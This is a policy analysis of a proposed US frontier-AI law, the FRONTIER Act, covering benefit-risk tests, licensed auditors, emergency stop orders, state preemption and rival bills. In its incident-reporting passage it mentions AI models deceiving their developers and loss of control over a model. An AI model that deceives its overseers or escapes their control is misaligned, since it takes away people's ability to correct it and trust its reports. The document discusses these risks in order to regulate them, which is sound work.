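People who favour this approach can point to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs with dangerous side effects if they help enough patients. People also die when a useful drug is refused, and a model that speeds up medical research could similarly save many lives. But a drug's side effects mostly fall on patients who hope to benefit from it and have agreed to take it, whereas a pandemic that a model helped cause would also kill people who had never used the model. Airliner rules, by contrast, require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, which engineers commonly take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer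 cannot relax that limit by showing that a route is profitable.

Emergent capabilities make the test hard to apply. Suppose the assessor estimates a 1 per cent risk from known dangers, and the break-even point is 4 per cent. The model passes if all the undiscovered dangers together add less than three percentage points. Nobody has a good method for estimating this additional risk, and if "foreseeable" excludes unpredicted abilities, the assessor might leave it out. Experience won't settle the question soon either, because by the rule of three it would take about 75 comparable releases without a catastrophe (3/0.04) to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per release is below 4 per cent.

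The result also depends on how the assessor values lives, since the bill gives no figure. The US Department of Transportation uses about $13 million for each death prevented. At that value, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, and a model worth $40 billion would break even if its chance of causing that disaster were about 0.3 per cent.

Benefits are easy to count twice. If a rival's model already provides 90 per cent of the $40 billion, the new one adds only $4 billion, and its break-even probability falls to 0.4 per cent. The bill does not specify whether the assessor should count a model's total benefit, which developers would prefer, or only what it adds.

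Risks that are each acceptable can also add up to one that few people would accept. If six developers each release a model with an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22 per cent (1 − 0.96⁶). If each developer releases another such model in each of the next two years, the chance over the three years is about 52 per cent (1 − 0.96¹⁸). Six IVOs could each correctly report that their client's models were at the limit, but none would be responsible for adding up the risks. A statute could instead set a limit for the whole industry, though someone would then have to divide it among competitors.

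The test also leaves out harm that doesn't qualify as catastrophic. Suppose a model brings $40 billion in benefits and has an expected catastrophic harm of $30 billion, but also causes $20 billion of small losses through fraud and bad advice. It does more harm than good, yet it passes unless the assessor subtracts those losses from the benefits. The simplest fix would be to define benefits as net of non-catastrophic harms.

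### When the government could stop a model

If an IVO concludes that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, it recommends changes. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives these exchanges, and the public gets a redacted report. But the bill does not directly require the developer to make the changes, or forbid it from releasing a model that fails the benefit and risk test. The Under Secretary's regulations might partly fill this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

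The power to stop a model applies only to an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, without prior notice if there is no time for it. This first order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by showing that the risk still exists.

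Breaking an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, so one that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The maximum in the state laws is a few million dollars.

An order would cover versions that the developer has fine-tuned and new models it trains on the old one's output, but it couldn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. It would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would leave the decision to one cabinet member, who does not need the Under Secretary's agreement and whose department also promotes American business.

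Most emergent capabilities would probably fall into the wide gap between inadequate safeguards and imminent catastrophe. If an IVO found in a test that a model could plan the attack on the transformers, no attack would yet be under way, so the developer could call the risk serious but not imminent and keep selling the model while it worked on a fix. A rule that delayed release until the IVO was satisfied would close the gap, but it would also give private firms considerable power over their clients' business.

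The bill handles incidents better than California does, but its rules are also incomplete. Developers must report stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Only one of these four requires actual harm. Whether the 2026 break-ins would have counted probably depends on "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it may never start for a developer that doesn't read its transcripts. The Under Secretary would send Congress anonymous totals once a year but has no duty to warn other developers, who could be making the same mistake.

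### What happens to state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of those risks or report incidents. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. New York City's rules for employers that use hiring software would therefore probably remain in force.

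This is much narrower than the June draft, but the new override has no end date, while the June one would have expired after three years. A single national rule has advantages, because a developer could otherwise face several overlapping audits, with scarce experts repeating each other's work.

The main problem is that the override covers more than the federal duties do. It applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers above 10²⁶ operations. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk audit of a smaller developer even if its model became as dangerous as today's largest. The override also covers reports of any event that bears on a model's potential for catastrophe, but federal law would require reports of only four kinds of incident. A near miss outside those four would go unreported, and states could not require developers to report it. Congress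 could fix both gaps by overriding state law only where a federal duty applies.

The bill would also override state audit requirements before federal ones take effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the override would apply immediately, since it has no starting date of its own, but frameworks and audits would not be compulsory until March 2028. Illinois's first compulsory audits, due from 1 January 2028, would not happen. If the first IVO got its licence on that date, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to retain one, and its first report might not be due until July 2029. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would remove the gap and have few drawbacks.

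### The rival proposals

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and had not agreed who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

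The duty of care could handle unexpected abilities better than a fixed list of tests, because a court could find that a careful developer would have searched harder for them. But courts generally decide this after something has gone wrong, so without rules on testing, a developer would have little idea beforehand how much searching was enough.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports that the draft uses the same thresholds for catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part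 on state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Outside check | Yearly auditor; licensed IVO for the largest developers | Negotiators disagree about who should test | Evaluators without a licence |
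| Power to stop a model | Secretary acts first; courts can review the final order | Government can block a release; developer can sue | Government must persuade a court first |
| State law | Overrides frontier-safety rules | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some state laws |

Whether the government or a court acts first matters most when a danger is discovered suddenly. Under Anthropic's approach, if a court takes three weeks to decide, a developer can keep a dangerous model on sale in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could mistakenly keep a harmless model off the market for up to 45 days. Someone who thinks such a mistake would cost a developer millions, while a delay could kill thousands of people, should prefer to let the government act first. Someone who expects officials to misuse the power against political opponents may reasonably prefer the court.

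The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's update. Donald Beyer had also joined Trahan in September to press House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In both proposals, a small change of wording, such as removing "foreseeable", can decide whether the law covers an unexpected ability.

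### Arguments for other designs

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because technology changes faster than legislators can write rules. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that IVOs can adapt in a way that fixed rules can't, and that most AI companies would have no new duties. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made a related proposal in 2019, in which governments would set goals and licensed private regulators would compete to find ways to meet them.

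Competition among verifiers could improve their methods, but as in Gujarat, their customers are the companies they judge. Freedman proposes holding verifiers accountable for results, but catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are doing a good job. If a careless IVO had one client with a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that the client caused none in five years (0.96⁵). The Under Secretary would need to check verifiers' work directly, by repeating assessments or planting flaws for verifiers to find.

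The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, favours voluntary frameworks. The case for them is that nobody yet knows which tests work, and a law may force everyone to keep using poor ones. METR's access to Anthropic, which no law required, shows that voluntary arrangements can produce useful findings, but they work less well when a developer expects a bad result. In 2018 the center's Joshua New and Daniel Castro argued that regulators should focus on the companies that use algorithms and on the harm that results. This would help with harms such as biased hiring, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out, but it would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

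Supporters of liability want developers to pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless, so a developer has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. However, no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. A developer with $100 billion faces at most $4 billion in expected damages from a 4 per cent risk of one, while the public's expected loss is $40 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, and that developers carry insurance. Diffuse harm would remain a problem because victims can't identify who caused it. The FRONTIER Act leaves ordinary liability law in place for developers and does not treat an IVO's approval as a defence.

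*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would rely more on the government. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards, as they do for dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the developers, as supervisors do in banking and nuclear power, and developers would no longer control who examines them. But hazard levels still depend on knowing what a model can do, and the government would have to hire people whom developers can pay far more.

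The FRONTIER Act does little to build that capacity. The June draft would have established in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main tester, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill does not mention the centre and gives nearly all the work to the new Under Secretary. The bill authorizes no budget for the new office, which would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days.

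Defenders of state authority argue that states have acted while Congress has not, and can point to the three laws described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One state can also try an approach, such as Illinois's compulsory audit, before others copy it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let employees confidentially report critical safety incidents, but it would not stop their employer from firing them for it. The June draft had such protections, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Restoring them would be especially useful for detecting emergent capabilities, since employees are often the first to see a model do something strange.

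### What any statute has to settle

None of these proposals would create a body to watch for harms across the whole economy. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because one office would receive incident reports from all frontier developers and IVO reports on the largest ones. That office could notice that several developers had made the same mistake, as happened in the 2026 cybersecurity tests. But the bill does not require the office to compare these reports, and the office would not know which hospitals, banks or employers depend on which model. To find correlated failures, a public body would need the power to collect that information and to order identical tests of systems from many suppliers. It would also need money for long-running surveys to detect diffuse harm.

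The table lists the choices a federal statute must specify and what the July bill leaves unspecified. The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act do not yet settle most of these choices.

| What to specify | What the FRONTIER Act provides | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: which developers, models and users | Three tiers based on computing power, revenue and spending | Dangerous models below the thresholds; large laboratories without revenue; companies that use AI |
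| Harms: which ones count | Large, single-incident catastrophes of listed kinds | Diffuse harm; most correlated failures; whether unpredicted abilities are "foreseeable" |
| Standard: what counts as safe enough | Compliance with the developer's framework; for the largest developers, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | How to value lives, overlapping benefits and undiscovered dangers; a limit on the industry's total risk |
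| Access: what the assessor can examine | Staff, systems and unredacted records | A minimum amount of open-ended testing; explicit rights to fine-tune models and search training data |
| Auditor: who chooses, pays and checks it | Developer chooses; IVOs need a licence; some rules on conflicts of interest | Random assignment, pooled fees and limits on switching; a required share of repeat assessments |
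| Timing: when checks happen | Audits every year; IVO reports at least every six months and after certain discoveries | Approval before release; a duty to search for incidents; state rules during the transition |
| Consequences: what follows a bad finding | Fines, licence revocation and emergency orders | A clear duty to fix inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent; fines for dishonest IVOs |
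| A body watching the whole economy | One office that receives developers' reports | A register of who depends on which model; common tests; surveys of diffuse harm |
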